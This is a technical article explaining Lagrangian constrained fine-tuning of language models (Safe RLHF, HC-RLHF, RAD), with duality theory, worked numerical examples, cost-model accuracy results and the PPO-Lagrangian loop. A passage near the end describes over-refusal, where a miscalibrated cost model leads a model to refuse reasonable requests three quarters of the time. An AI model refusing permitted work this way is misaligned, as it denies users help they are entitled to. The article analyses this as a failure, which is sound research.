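# Lagrangian methods for safety-constrained fine-tuning of language models

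## The constrained problem and what a Lagrange multiplier does

Lagrangian methods for safety-constrained fine-tuning train a language model to respond as helpfully as it can while keeping the average harmfulness of its responses under a chosen limit. They use a technique from mathematical optimisation, named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange, that turns the limit into a penalty in the training objective. A number called the multiplier sets how heavily the penalty counts. During training, the multiplier rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model stays within it. The best-known of these methods is Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023.

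### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model responds to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It normally draws each token at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many responses, and the model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores for them, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here, the policy is the language model, viewed as a distribution over responses.

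Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of fitting a language model to what people want. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use these comparisons to train a reward model. This is a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, people choose each response half the time, and if A scores two points higher, they choose A about 88% of the time.

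In the last stage, developers train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of tokens that led to better scores than expected. A clipping rule keeps each update small.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that maximises its score without restraint can end up with strange text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore includes a KL penalty: β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the probability that the policy gives to its responses and the probability that a frozen reference model gives to them. The reference is normally the model as it stood after the first stage. With E for the average over prompts and the policy's responses, the objective is

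maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ reference)

A large β holds the policy close to where it started.

### A weight or a limit

A single reward model has to combine everything people want from a response into one score, and some of those wants conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is less harmful. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless. They therefore asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a cost model alongside the reward model. The cost model gives a score c(x, y) for how harmful response y to prompt x is, and a score above zero means the response is harmful.

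PPO maximises a single number, so the two scores have to be combined. The simplest way is to choose a fixed weight ν before training and use r − ν·c as the reward, which Dai and colleagues call reward shaping. But whoever picks ν has to decide how many points of helpfulness one point of harmfulness is worth, and there is no obvious way to know that. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) object in *Position* that such a coefficient fixes a trade-off but does not directly set the level of harm the model reaches. They add that lowering the coefficient relaxes the safety requirement yet passes for ordinary tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see a change to a stated limit. They concede that a weight is the more natural choice for a soft preference, or where no clear threshold exists.

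The alternative is to state the limit and look for the most helpful policy that respects it. This formulation predates language models. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a threshold, and admits only policies that keep each expected total cost at or below its threshold. The total usually discounts later steps. Later authors cite Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the framework.

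Researchers have since applied the framework to electric grids, networking, finance and robotics (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*). A robot may have to finish a task while staying inside a region or keeping some charge in its battery. Some designers set the weights on such requirements by hand, for example when teaching humanoid robots complex movements, while others used algorithms that adjust the weights during training. The second approach became a standard tool in safe reinforcement learning, which studies learning under constraints. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, presents it as a small addition to PPO and its relative TRPO. The modified algorithm subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight according to the violation after each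 round of policy updates.

Dai and colleagues applied this to language models in 2023, and believed they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. In the simplest version, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the process ends after that one action. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses their formulation as the standard constrained objective for testing a new algorithm on language models.

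### The Lagrangian and its dual

With τ for the threshold, the highest average cost that the constraint allows, the problem reads

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ reference)
subject to:  E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Chittepu and colleagues state the problem in this form, and so do Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, with τ set to zero. Dai and colleagues leave the KL term out of the formula and add it when they train. The limit applies to the average over responses. A limit on every response would be stricter, but as Du and colleagues note, a neural network can hardly meet a condition on every response it might produce.

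The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ reference) − λ·(E[c(x, y)] − τ),  with λ ≥ 0

The bracket is the violation, the average cost minus the threshold, and λ is the multiplier. For a fixed policy, how small L can get as λ varies depends on whether the policy respects the limit. If the policy exceeds the limit, the violation is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without bound. If the policy respects the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the original objective. A policy that maximises this smallest value is therefore the best of those that respect the limit, so the constrained problem can be written as max over π of min over λ of L.

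Training methods take the two operations in the opposite order, min over λ of max over π. They do this because, for a fixed λ, the inner problem is ordinary RLHF with r − λ·c as the reward, which developers already know how to do. Dai and colleagues write the same problem with the signs reversed, minimising over the model and maximising over λ. When there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

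Swapping the order is harmless only if both orders give the same answer, and we can use duality theory to check whether they do. The dual function g(λ) is the largest value of L that any policy can reach for a given λ. The policy that solves the constrained problem is one of the candidates in that maximisation, and because it respects the limit, the term −λ·(violation) adds zero or a positive amount to its score. Each value of g is therefore an upper bound on the constrained optimum, and minimising over λ gives the tightest such bound. The duality gap is the difference between that tightest bound and the constrained optimum.

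For the problem above, the gap is zero if at least one policy has an average cost strictly below τ (Slater's condition). This is because expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the probabilities that the policy assigns to responses, and the KL term makes the objective concave. Paternain and colleagues proved the same result for agents that act over many steps, where the objective is not concave in the policy. They rewrote the problem in terms of how often the policy visits each state-action pair. Reward and cost are linear in those frequencies, and the set of achievable frequencies is convex. They also showed that restricting the policy to a neural network introduces only a small gap if the network can closely approximate any policy. Their theorem compares optimal values, so a zero gap does not by itself guarantee that a training run will reach the optimum.

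The dual function g also explains why the multiplier should move with the violation. Chittepu and colleagues show that the slope of g at λ is the threshold τ minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ, which is the violation with its sign reversed. They also show that g is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. Gradient descent on g raises λ when the average cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below, which is the update rule of Lagrangian training.

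At the optimum, either λ is positive and the average cost equals the threshold, or λ is zero and the constraint makes no difference because the most helpful policy already satisfies it. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that the product of the multiplier and the violation is zero.

The multiplier at the solution, λ, also measures how much reward the developer gives up for a little more safety. If the developer tightens the threshold by a small amount, the best attainable value of the objective falls by λ times that amount. Economists would call λ a shadow price. The developer chooses the permitted amount of harm and the optimisation determines λ, whereas a developer using a fixed weight chooses the trade-off in advance and learns the resulting amount of harm afterwards.

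### A worked example with two responses

Suppose that there is one prompt and that the model can give only two responses. The safe one has reward 1 and cost −1. The harmful one has reward 3 and cost +3. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of the harmful response. The average reward is 1 + 2p and the average cost is −1 + 4p, so the limit "average cost at most 0" means p ≤ 0.25. Reward grows with p, and without a KL penalty the best permitted policy gives the harmful response a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 1.5. (That a quarter of the responses may be harmful follows from constraining the average.)

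The Lagrangian for τ = 0 is (1 + 2p) − λ(−1 + 4p), which rearranges to 1 + λ + (2 − 4λ)p. The sign of 2 − 4λ determines the best choice of p, which is 1 for λ below 0.5 and 0 for λ above 0.5. The dual function is therefore the larger of 3 − 3λ and 1 + λ. Its minimum is 1.5, where the two lines cross at λ = 0.5. This equals the constrained optimum, so there is no duality gap. The multiplier of 0.5 also matches the rate at which reward falls as the threshold tightens. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.1 reduces p to 0.225 and the reward to 1.45, a loss of 0.5 per unit of tightening.

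However, knowing the right multiplier does not determine which policy to use. At λ = 0.5, the coefficient of p vanishes and every policy scores 1.5. At any other value, the maximiser is either always harmful or never harmful, so it misses the answer at 0.25. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a task where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No pair of weights singles out a policy that does so. They explain that an unconstrained decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, while a constrained one often needs a policy that randomises, and fixing the weights turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The same four researchers had proved two years earlier that the duality gap is zero. The two results are compatible because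 a zero gap means that the optimal values agree, but the optimal policy may still be hard to recover from the multiplier.

The KL penalty removes the tie. Let the reference model give each response a probability of one half. For a fixed λ, the best policy has a closed form, which both Du and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues use: multiply the reference probability of each response by exp((r − λ·c)/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The harmful response has r − λ·c = 3 − 3λ, the safe one 1 + λ, and the difference is 2 − 4λ. Hence

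p = σ((2 − 4λ)/β)

Now p falls smoothly as λ grows, and each λ gives exactly one policy. Setting β = 1 and p = 0.25 gives 2 − 4λ = −ln 3, so the right multiplier is (2 + ln 3)/4, about 0.775. It is larger than 0.5 because the penalty on cost has to overcome the reference model's pull on p towards one half as well as the higher reward. Tightening the threshold by 0.1 still lowers the reward by 0.05, but it now also raises the KL penalty by 0.029. The total loss of 0.079 is close to 0.1 times the multiplier.

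| Weight on cost (λ or ν) | p without KL penalty | p with β = 1 | Average reward, β = 1 | Average cost, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.881 | 2.76 | +2.52 |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.500 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.775 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.119 | 1.24 | −0.52 |

The first row also illustrates slackness. With no penalty on cost, the average cost settles at 2.52, so the right multiplier for any threshold above 2.52 would be zero.

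How sharply the average cost responds to λ depends on β. Chittepu and colleagues show that as λ increases, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. In the example, the variance at the solution is 3, so with β = 1, raising λ by 0.01 above its right value lowers the average cost by about 0.03. With β = 0.1, the right value is about 0.527, and the same step lowers the average cost by about 0.27. At this smaller β, the model gives the harmful response 98% of the time when λ = 0.4 and only 2% of the time when λ = 0.6, so a weak KL penalty brings back something close to the jump.

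The table also shows what fixed weights would do. A developer who sets ν = 0.5 ends up with an average cost of +1, well over the limit. Setting ν = 1 gives about −0.52, which is further below the limit than necessary and gives up about a quarter of a point of reward that the constraint would have allowed. A developer could not easily tell in advance that either weight was wrong. Setting ν = 0.775 would give exactly the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that in a convex problem, the constrained solution is among the optima for a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier. They also point out that fixed weighting is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. In the convex case, then, a well-chosen fixed weight can reach any solution the adaptive method can, and the adaptive method's advantage is that it searches for the weight during the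 run.

That advantage matters because the right weight changes whenever the scores change. Suppose a new reward model gives the harmful response 5 instead of 3. The limit still means p ≤ 0.25, so the threshold needs no revision. But the old weight of 0.775 now yields p = 0.71 and an average cost of about +1.84. The right multiplier is now 1.275.

When a problem is not convex, there may be no fixed weight on the constraint that gives the correct solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, with x between 0 and π/2. For any positive weight c, the sum cos x + c·sin x is concave on this interval, so its minimum lies at an endpoint, where sin x is either 1, which violates the constraint, or 0, which is lower than the constraint requires. The true solution lies in between, so no fixed weight reaches it. The plain Lagrangian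 update does not settle there either, unless it is damped. It is hard to tell from theory how far this problem extends to language models. The constrained problem is convex in the response probabilities, which a large network can approximate closely, but training changes the network's parameters, and the problem is not convex in those.

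## How harmfulness is scored and what the constraint requires

In the two-response example, the costs were given. In practice, a cost model trained on people's judgements assigns them, and the constraint limits harm only to the extent that these scores measure it accurately.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues collected their labels in two stages. Annotators first marked each response to a prompt as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 categories of harm. The list includes hate speech, violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and child abuse, and less clear-cut matters such as controversial political topics. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotators then compared two responses to the same prompt and ranked them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two responses in a pair may both be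 safe or both be unsafe.

The model in training generated three to six responses for each prompt. The team ran three rounds, each of which involved labelling responses, training the reward and cost models, and fine-tuning the policy. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses from the latest model. A data firm supplied 70 annotators, chosen from about 200 candidates, and the researchers accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample from it.

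To test whether separating helpfulness from safety helped, Dai and colleagues also had annotators give a single overall ranking to responses from the first round. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the single ranking, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In spot checks, the researchers' agreement with the annotators fell from at least 90% to below 80% with the single ranking. Ordinary RLHF on the single ranking made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. The gain in annotator agreement is modest, and the safety labels are still noisy, since random choices between two responses would agree half the time.

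### The cost model's loss and its zero point

The cost model starts as a pretrained language model, LLaMA-7B, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Suppose annotators ranked response y₁ as more harmful than y₂. Leaving out the prompt, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·c(y₂))

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the ranking loss that also trains reward models, and it shrinks as y₁ scores further above y₂. The other two terms are a classification loss, which pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these as comparisons too: each response competes with an imaginary response that sits exactly on the border between safe and harmful and scores zero.

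The ranking term alone cannot place that border, because it depends only on the difference between scores. For two safe responses with scores of −1 and −3, the ranking term is 0.13 and the whole loss is 0.49. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the ranking term at 0.13, but the first response now scores +1 despite its safe label, and the whole loss rises to 1.75.

With a fixed weight, the best policy does not depend on where the border lies, because adding a constant to every cost lowers r − ν·c by the same amount for every response. The multiplier, however, responds to the violation, which the constant changes directly. In the two-response example, the costs were −1 and +3, and the limit of zero allowed the harmful response up to a quarter of the time. Subtracting 2 from both costs gives −3 and +1, and the same limit allows it up to three quarters of the time. Adding 2 gives +1 and +5, so no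 policy can meet the limit and the multiplier would rise without end. A fixed weight of 0.775 with β = 1 gives the harmful response 25% of the time in all three cases.

Dai and colleagues report the accuracy of their cost models on held-out labels. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that they trained on balanced data from all three rounds and used for evaluation.

| Cost model accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Combined |
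|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two responses by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Classifying a response as safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Classification accuracy fell after the first round, when the adversarial prompts were introduced. At about 85% accuracy, roughly one response in seven gets a score on the wrong side of zero. Ranking accuracy is harder to judge because annotators often disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their choices.

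The team also dropped the ranking term and used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. Training then reduced harm far less than with the full cost model, although they show this result only in a chart. In their explanation, the rankings give the policy a direction to move in, while the safety labels determine when the multiplier should decrease. Training a classifier does little to separate a mildly harmful response from a gravely harmful one once it classifies both correctly.

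### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first require the cost to be at most zero for every prompt and every response that the model might generate. A language model normally gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability, so no amount of sampling could confirm that all of them are safe. They therefore limit only the average cost, which they can estimate from a batch of sampled responses. The average cost also has the same form as the average reward, so the same reinforcement learning algorithm can handle both.

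The price of this change is that very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Here are three invented batches of five responses each.

| Batch | Costs | Average | Harmful responses | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 of 5 | −1 |
| B | −4, −4, −4, −3, +10 | −1 | 1 of 5 | +10 |
| C | −9, +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1 | 4 of 5 | +1 |

With a threshold of zero, all three batches have a violation of −1, and the multiplier falls by the same amount after each. A model that produced batch B could even have met the limit by making its safe responses safer still, without touching the harmful one. (A penalty that charges each response only for the part of its cost above the threshold would prevent this.)

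Dai and colleagues describe the threshold as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only loosely. If no score can fall below −C, as Du and colleagues assume in their theory, Markov's inequality implies that an average score of at most τ limits the share of harmful responses to 1 + τ/C. For τ = 0 this is 100%, which is no limit, and for τ = −3 and C = 10 it is 70%. Trained models do much better than this worst case, and most responses from the fine-tuned models in Dai and colleagues' charts score below zero, but the constraint does not guarantee that result.

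The average is also taken over prompts. If a training set contains many innocuous requests whose answers have very low costs, the model can give harmful responses to other prompts and still meet the constraint. How strict a given threshold is therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

Because the loss uses a logistic function, a score reflects how confidently one could predict that annotators would call a response harmful, or more harmful than another, rather than how much damage the response would do. A response that scores +6 is not twice as harmful as one that scores +3, but it counts twice as much in the average.

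### HC-RLHF: bounding the chance of a violation

A training run measures the average harmfulness score on a sample, so a model can meet the threshold there and exceed it in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) proposes HC-RLHF, a method that limits how often this happens. The developer chooses the threshold and an acceptable failure probability δ, and sets some prompts aside for a final test.

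During training, the method enforces a deliberately pessimistic constraint: the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must not exceed the threshold. The margin is there because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same prompts, and a version that looks safe may simply have been lucky. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier enforces the constraint. The finished model then responds to the prompts that the developer set aside, and the method computes an upper bound on its average cost:

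upper bound = sample average + t·s/√m

Here m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can use the earlier model.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ. Such a model can pass the test only if its true average lies above the computed bound, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, and the researchers acknowledge that people who rephrase requests to evade detection would weaken the guarantee.

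HC-RLHF protects against an unlucky sample, but its guarantee still concerns an average, so low scores can still offset high ones. For the invented batches with δ = 0.1 and a threshold of zero, the upper bounds are −1 for A, about 3.2 for B and about 2.1 for C, so only A passes. B and C fail because five responses are too few to be sure of the average. With 4,000 responses in the same proportions as batch B, the bound would be about −0.9 and the model would pass, even though a fifth of its responses score +10.

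In 30 trials with a small model (Qwen2-1.5B), a threshold of zero and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. This is fairly good support for the bound, because a method that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model. On a larger model, with one run per method at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

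The pessimistic constraint did not make the responses less helpful in the HC-RLHF paper's tests. GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF model's response more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29.

In their experiments, Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings, without Safe RLHF's classification terms. Nothing in that loss sets zero as the border between safe and harmful, so a guarantee that the average cost is below zero does not ensure that it is on the safe side of that border.

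### RAD: constraining the whole distribution

Offsetting is possible because an average doesn't depend on how costs are spread. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's, using a method called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance). The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost level. Equivalently, if we sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, the new model's cost is no higher at any position, or quantile.

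Full dominance is hard to train for directly, so RAD uses a relaxed version. At each quantile, it measures how far the new model's cost is below the reference model's, counts only the improvements, and requires their average to be at least κ. A multiplier also enforces this requirement. During training, RAD estimates the quantiles from sampled responses and gives a response extra reward based on which quantiles its cost is at or below.

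The relaxation matters because counting only improvements can hide deterioration elsewhere. Suppose the reference model's costs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. When batch B's costs are sorted and compared with these position by position, they improve by 2, 3, 4 and 4 at the first four positions and worsen by 8 at the last. The average improvement is 2.6 if the last position counts as zero, compared with 1.2 for batch A, which contains nothing harmful. With κ = 2.5, batch B would satisfy the constraint and batch A would not.

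Chittepu and colleagues rule this out on the condition that the new model is no worse than the reference model at any quantile. They guarantee that its average cost is then lower by at least κ. They say that deteriorations at individual quantiles typically shrink towards zero as training converges, but the constraint does not enforce this.

RAD also lets the developer weight some quantiles more than others, and the guarantee then applies to a weighted average of the sorted costs. Equal weights give the ordinary average, while putting all the weight on the worst tenth gives a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Putting more weight on the worst costs addresses offsetting more directly. If only the worst fifth counts, batch A improves on the reference by 3, while batch B shows no improvement and fails.

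The experiments compared seven weightings with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model, running each three times. By the cost model's own scores, 93% of the Safe RLHF model's responses were safe. The five weightings that emphasise high costs across a range of quantiles reached 94% to 97%, while equal weights reached 92% and a weighting centred on a single quantile reached 88%. The CVaR version clearly reduced the worst costs, but its average cost was somewhat higher than Safe RLHF's, as expected because CVaR ignores the rest of the distribution. Its helpfulness scores were also lower.

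GPT-4o-mini compared the harmlessness of the models' responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The RAD version with exponentially rising weights won 28% of comparisons against Safe RLHF and lost 20%, while the version with equal weights won 38% and lost 40%. The benefit seems to come more from emphasizing the tail than from comparing distributions. The RAD models also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the Safe RLHF baseline, which may account for part of the difference.

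RAD's cost model was also trained only on rankings. This is less of a problem for RAD's constraint, because a constant added to every cost cancels when RAD subtracts one model's costs from the other's. The reported percentages of safe responses still depend on where zero falls on the cost scale.

### Keywords and meaning

All of these constraints treat the cost model's scores as correct. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts more to alarming words than to what a response means. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says this is not possible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scores this response at +0.80, on the harmful side of zero. It scores a refusal that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical" at +0.70.

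Their larger tests point the same way:

- XSTest is a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Judging a Safe RLHF model's responses, human reviewers counted 221 correct answers to the harmless prompts and 179 correct refusals of the harmful ones. The cost model's scores gave 18 and 14.
- For 1,000 prompts from the authors' own collection, the cost model rated 94 of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. A human expert confirmed that at least 714 were.
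- On 1,000 labelled examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, the cost model correctly scored all 534 harmful responses above zero, but scored only 44 of the 466 safe ones below it.

The last result is an accuracy of 58%, far below the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported, and the discrepancy has no obvious explanation. A uniform upward shift in the scores would produce much the same counts, even if the cost model were not sensitive to keywords. The second result is also surprising, because Safe RLHF trains the policy until its average cost is below the threshold, so most of its responses should score below zero. Different prompts may explain some of this. The counts show that the cost model, as Pandit and colleagues ran it, classifies most safe responses as harmful. The evidence that keywords are the cause comes more from the individual examples.

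Pandit and colleagues also suggest a structural explanation. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons might outweigh the labels and give a safe response a score above zero because others are safer. In their calculation, this happens with as few as five responses. But the calculation counts each label only once. The loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. In Pandit and colleagues' example, a safe response is compared with a safer one whose score is fixed at −0.9. If the labels count once per pair, the best score for the first response is −0.45, which is still on the safe side.

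Pandit and colleagues' remedy is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people labelled according to meaning. When they replaced the Safe RLHF cost model with this classifier and kept the same Lagrangian training, the share of responses that human reviewers judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%, and the share judged both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 65.6%. This does not settle whether rankings help, although it seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a plain classifier makes a poor cost signal. The two classifiers had different training data, and Pandit and colleagues tested on prompts from the same collection that supplied their classifier's training examples. The results do suggest that the choice of cost model can matter a good deal even when the training method stays the same.

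### Errors that the multiplier cannot correct

The multiplier changes the weight on the cost, but not which of two responses has the higher cost. If the cost model assigns the lower cost to the more harmful response, raising the multiplier pushes the policy towards that response.

The two-response example shows how such an error can go unnoticed. Suppose the response with reward 3 and cost +3 is a harmless and useful answer to the novelist's question that the cost model has misjudged, and the other response is a refusal. With β = 1, the multiplier still settles at about 0.775 and the average cost at zero, and the model still refuses three quarters of the time. The developer sees that the constraint is exactly satisfied, even though users are having reasonable requests refused, a problem called over-refusal. A better way of updating the multiplier would only reach the same result more smoothly.

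Now suppose the harmful response is mildly worded, and the cost model scores it at −1, the same as the safe response. The average cost is then −1 whatever the policy does. The constraint appears to be met by a margin, so the multiplier falls to zero, and the model gives the harmful response 88% of the time. Even a large multiplier wouldn't change this, because the two responses have the same cost.

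An error that is the same on every response has the same effect as a change of threshold, so the developer can compensate by moving the threshold. Errors that vary between responses are harder to fix, because they require better labels or a better cost model. These errors also affect the guarantees of HC-RLHF and RAD, since both methods measure violations with the cost model's scores, and a response wrongly scored as safe counts as safe.

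## The training loop: updating the model and the multiplier in turn

Safe RLHF first trains the reward and cost models, then freezes both and fine-tunes the policy against them. It uses PPO-Lagrangian, which alternates between updating the policy with a PPO step and slightly adjusting the multiplier. Researchers call such methods primal-dual because the policy belongs to the original (primal) problem and the multiplier to its dual.

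### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Dai and colleagues repeat these steps throughout a training run:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, two per prompt in their runs.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each finished response.
3. Two critics, one for reward and one for cost, help turn these scores into advantages, which estimate how much higher or lower the score turned out than expected after each token.
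4. The algorithm takes the reward part minus λ times the cost part and divides the result by 1 + λ.
5. PPO updates the policy to increase this combined objective.
6. The algorithm adds the new costs to a moving average.
7. The multiplier rises if the moving average is above the threshold and falls if it is below.

PPO needs critics because the reward and cost models score only finished responses. A 300-token response gets one reward and one cost, but PPO must determine which tokens to make more likely. A critic is a network that predicts the final score of an unfinished response. If the predicted cost rises from −1 to +2 when the policy adds a token, that token has a cost advantage of about +3. Safe RLHF uses generalised advantage estimation, which combines such comparisons over shorter and longer stretches of the response.

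Ordinary RLHF with PPO has one critic. A single critic could also predict r − λ·c, but its target would change whenever λ did. Separate critics for reward and cost have targets that don't depend on λ, and the algorithm applies the current λ when it combines the advantages. Suppose a token has a reward advantage of +0.8 and a cost advantage of +0.5. At λ = 1, the combined advantage is (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15, so PPO makes the token more likely. At λ = 5, it is (0.8 − 2.5)/6, or about −0.28, so PPO makes the token less likely.

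Besides the multiplier, which is a single number, the loop therefore keeps six networks in memory: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model, the cost model and the two critics. Ordinary RLHF with PPO needs four. In Safe RLHF, the policy, reference, reward and cost models each have about seven billion parameters, so their weights together take up about 56 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

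In step 5, PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the response. Once the ratio has moved more than 10% in the direction the advantage favours, PPO's clipping rule removes the incentive to move it further. Dai and colleagues' published formula clips the reward and cost parts separately, and the cost clip is backwards. It sets no limit on changes that lower the cost, and it removes the incentive to correct a token's probability that has already moved too far in the direction that raises the cost. An implementation can avoid this by combining the two advantages into one number before clipping.

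The same update trains the policy to imitate ordinary examples of instruction-following, a common way of preserving a model's general abilities during RLHF. This imitation loss is not divided by 1 + λ, so imitation counts for more relative to reward as λ rises.

Dai and colleagues use a moving average in step 6 because the average cost of one batch is a noisy estimate of the policy's true average. Their formulas for the policy and multiplier updates both use values from the start of the iteration, so the order of the updates doesn't matter. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* instead takes several multiplier steps before each policy step. The violation doesn't change while the policy is fixed, so ten additive multiplier steps have the same effect as one step ten times as large, unless the multiplier reaches a bound. In the paper's test of its algorithm on Pythia-70m, a very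 small language model, the penalised objective improved during training.

### Dividing by 1 + λ and splitting the KL penalty

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. Without the division, they would add up to 2 at λ = 1 and to 6 at λ = 5, and a learning rate that worked at λ = 1 might produce steps that are too large at λ = 5. If the algorithm divided every term by 1 + λ, the best policy for a given λ would stay the same, because multiplying an objective by a positive number does not change which policy maximizes it.

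The KL penalty complicates this. Dai and colleagues charge half of it to the reward and half to the cost. Write k for the log-ratio whose average is the KL divergence. The reward then becomes r − (β/2)·k and the cost becomes c + (β/2)·k. Putting these into the combined objective gives

[(r − (β/2)·k) − λ·(c + (β/2)·k)] / (1 + λ) = (r − λ·c)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)·k

The KL penalty has a weight of β/2 in the reward part and λβ/2 in the cost part, for a total of (1 + λ)β/2. Dividing by 1 + λ to normalise the objective keeps the penalty's weight at β/2 for any λ, while the weight on reward shrinks as λ grows.

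| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Weight on KL | KL weight relative to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | β/2 | 0.5β |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | β/2 | β |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | β/2 | 3β |

If the whole KL penalty were applied to the reward, its weight after the division would be β/(1 + λ), or about 0.17β at λ = 5. The policy would then be freer to drift from the reference model just when the multiplier was largest. Splitting the penalty prevents this, but the loop then solves a slightly different problem from the one in the Lagrangian. The KL weight relative to reward is (β/2)·(1 + λ) rather than β, so it depends on the multiplier's final value.

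In the two-response example with β = 1, the right multiplier changes from 0.775 to about 0.739. The solution is still p = 0.25, because with only two responses the limit alone determines p. With many possible responses, several policies can have the same average cost, and changing the KL weight would generally change which of them is the solution.

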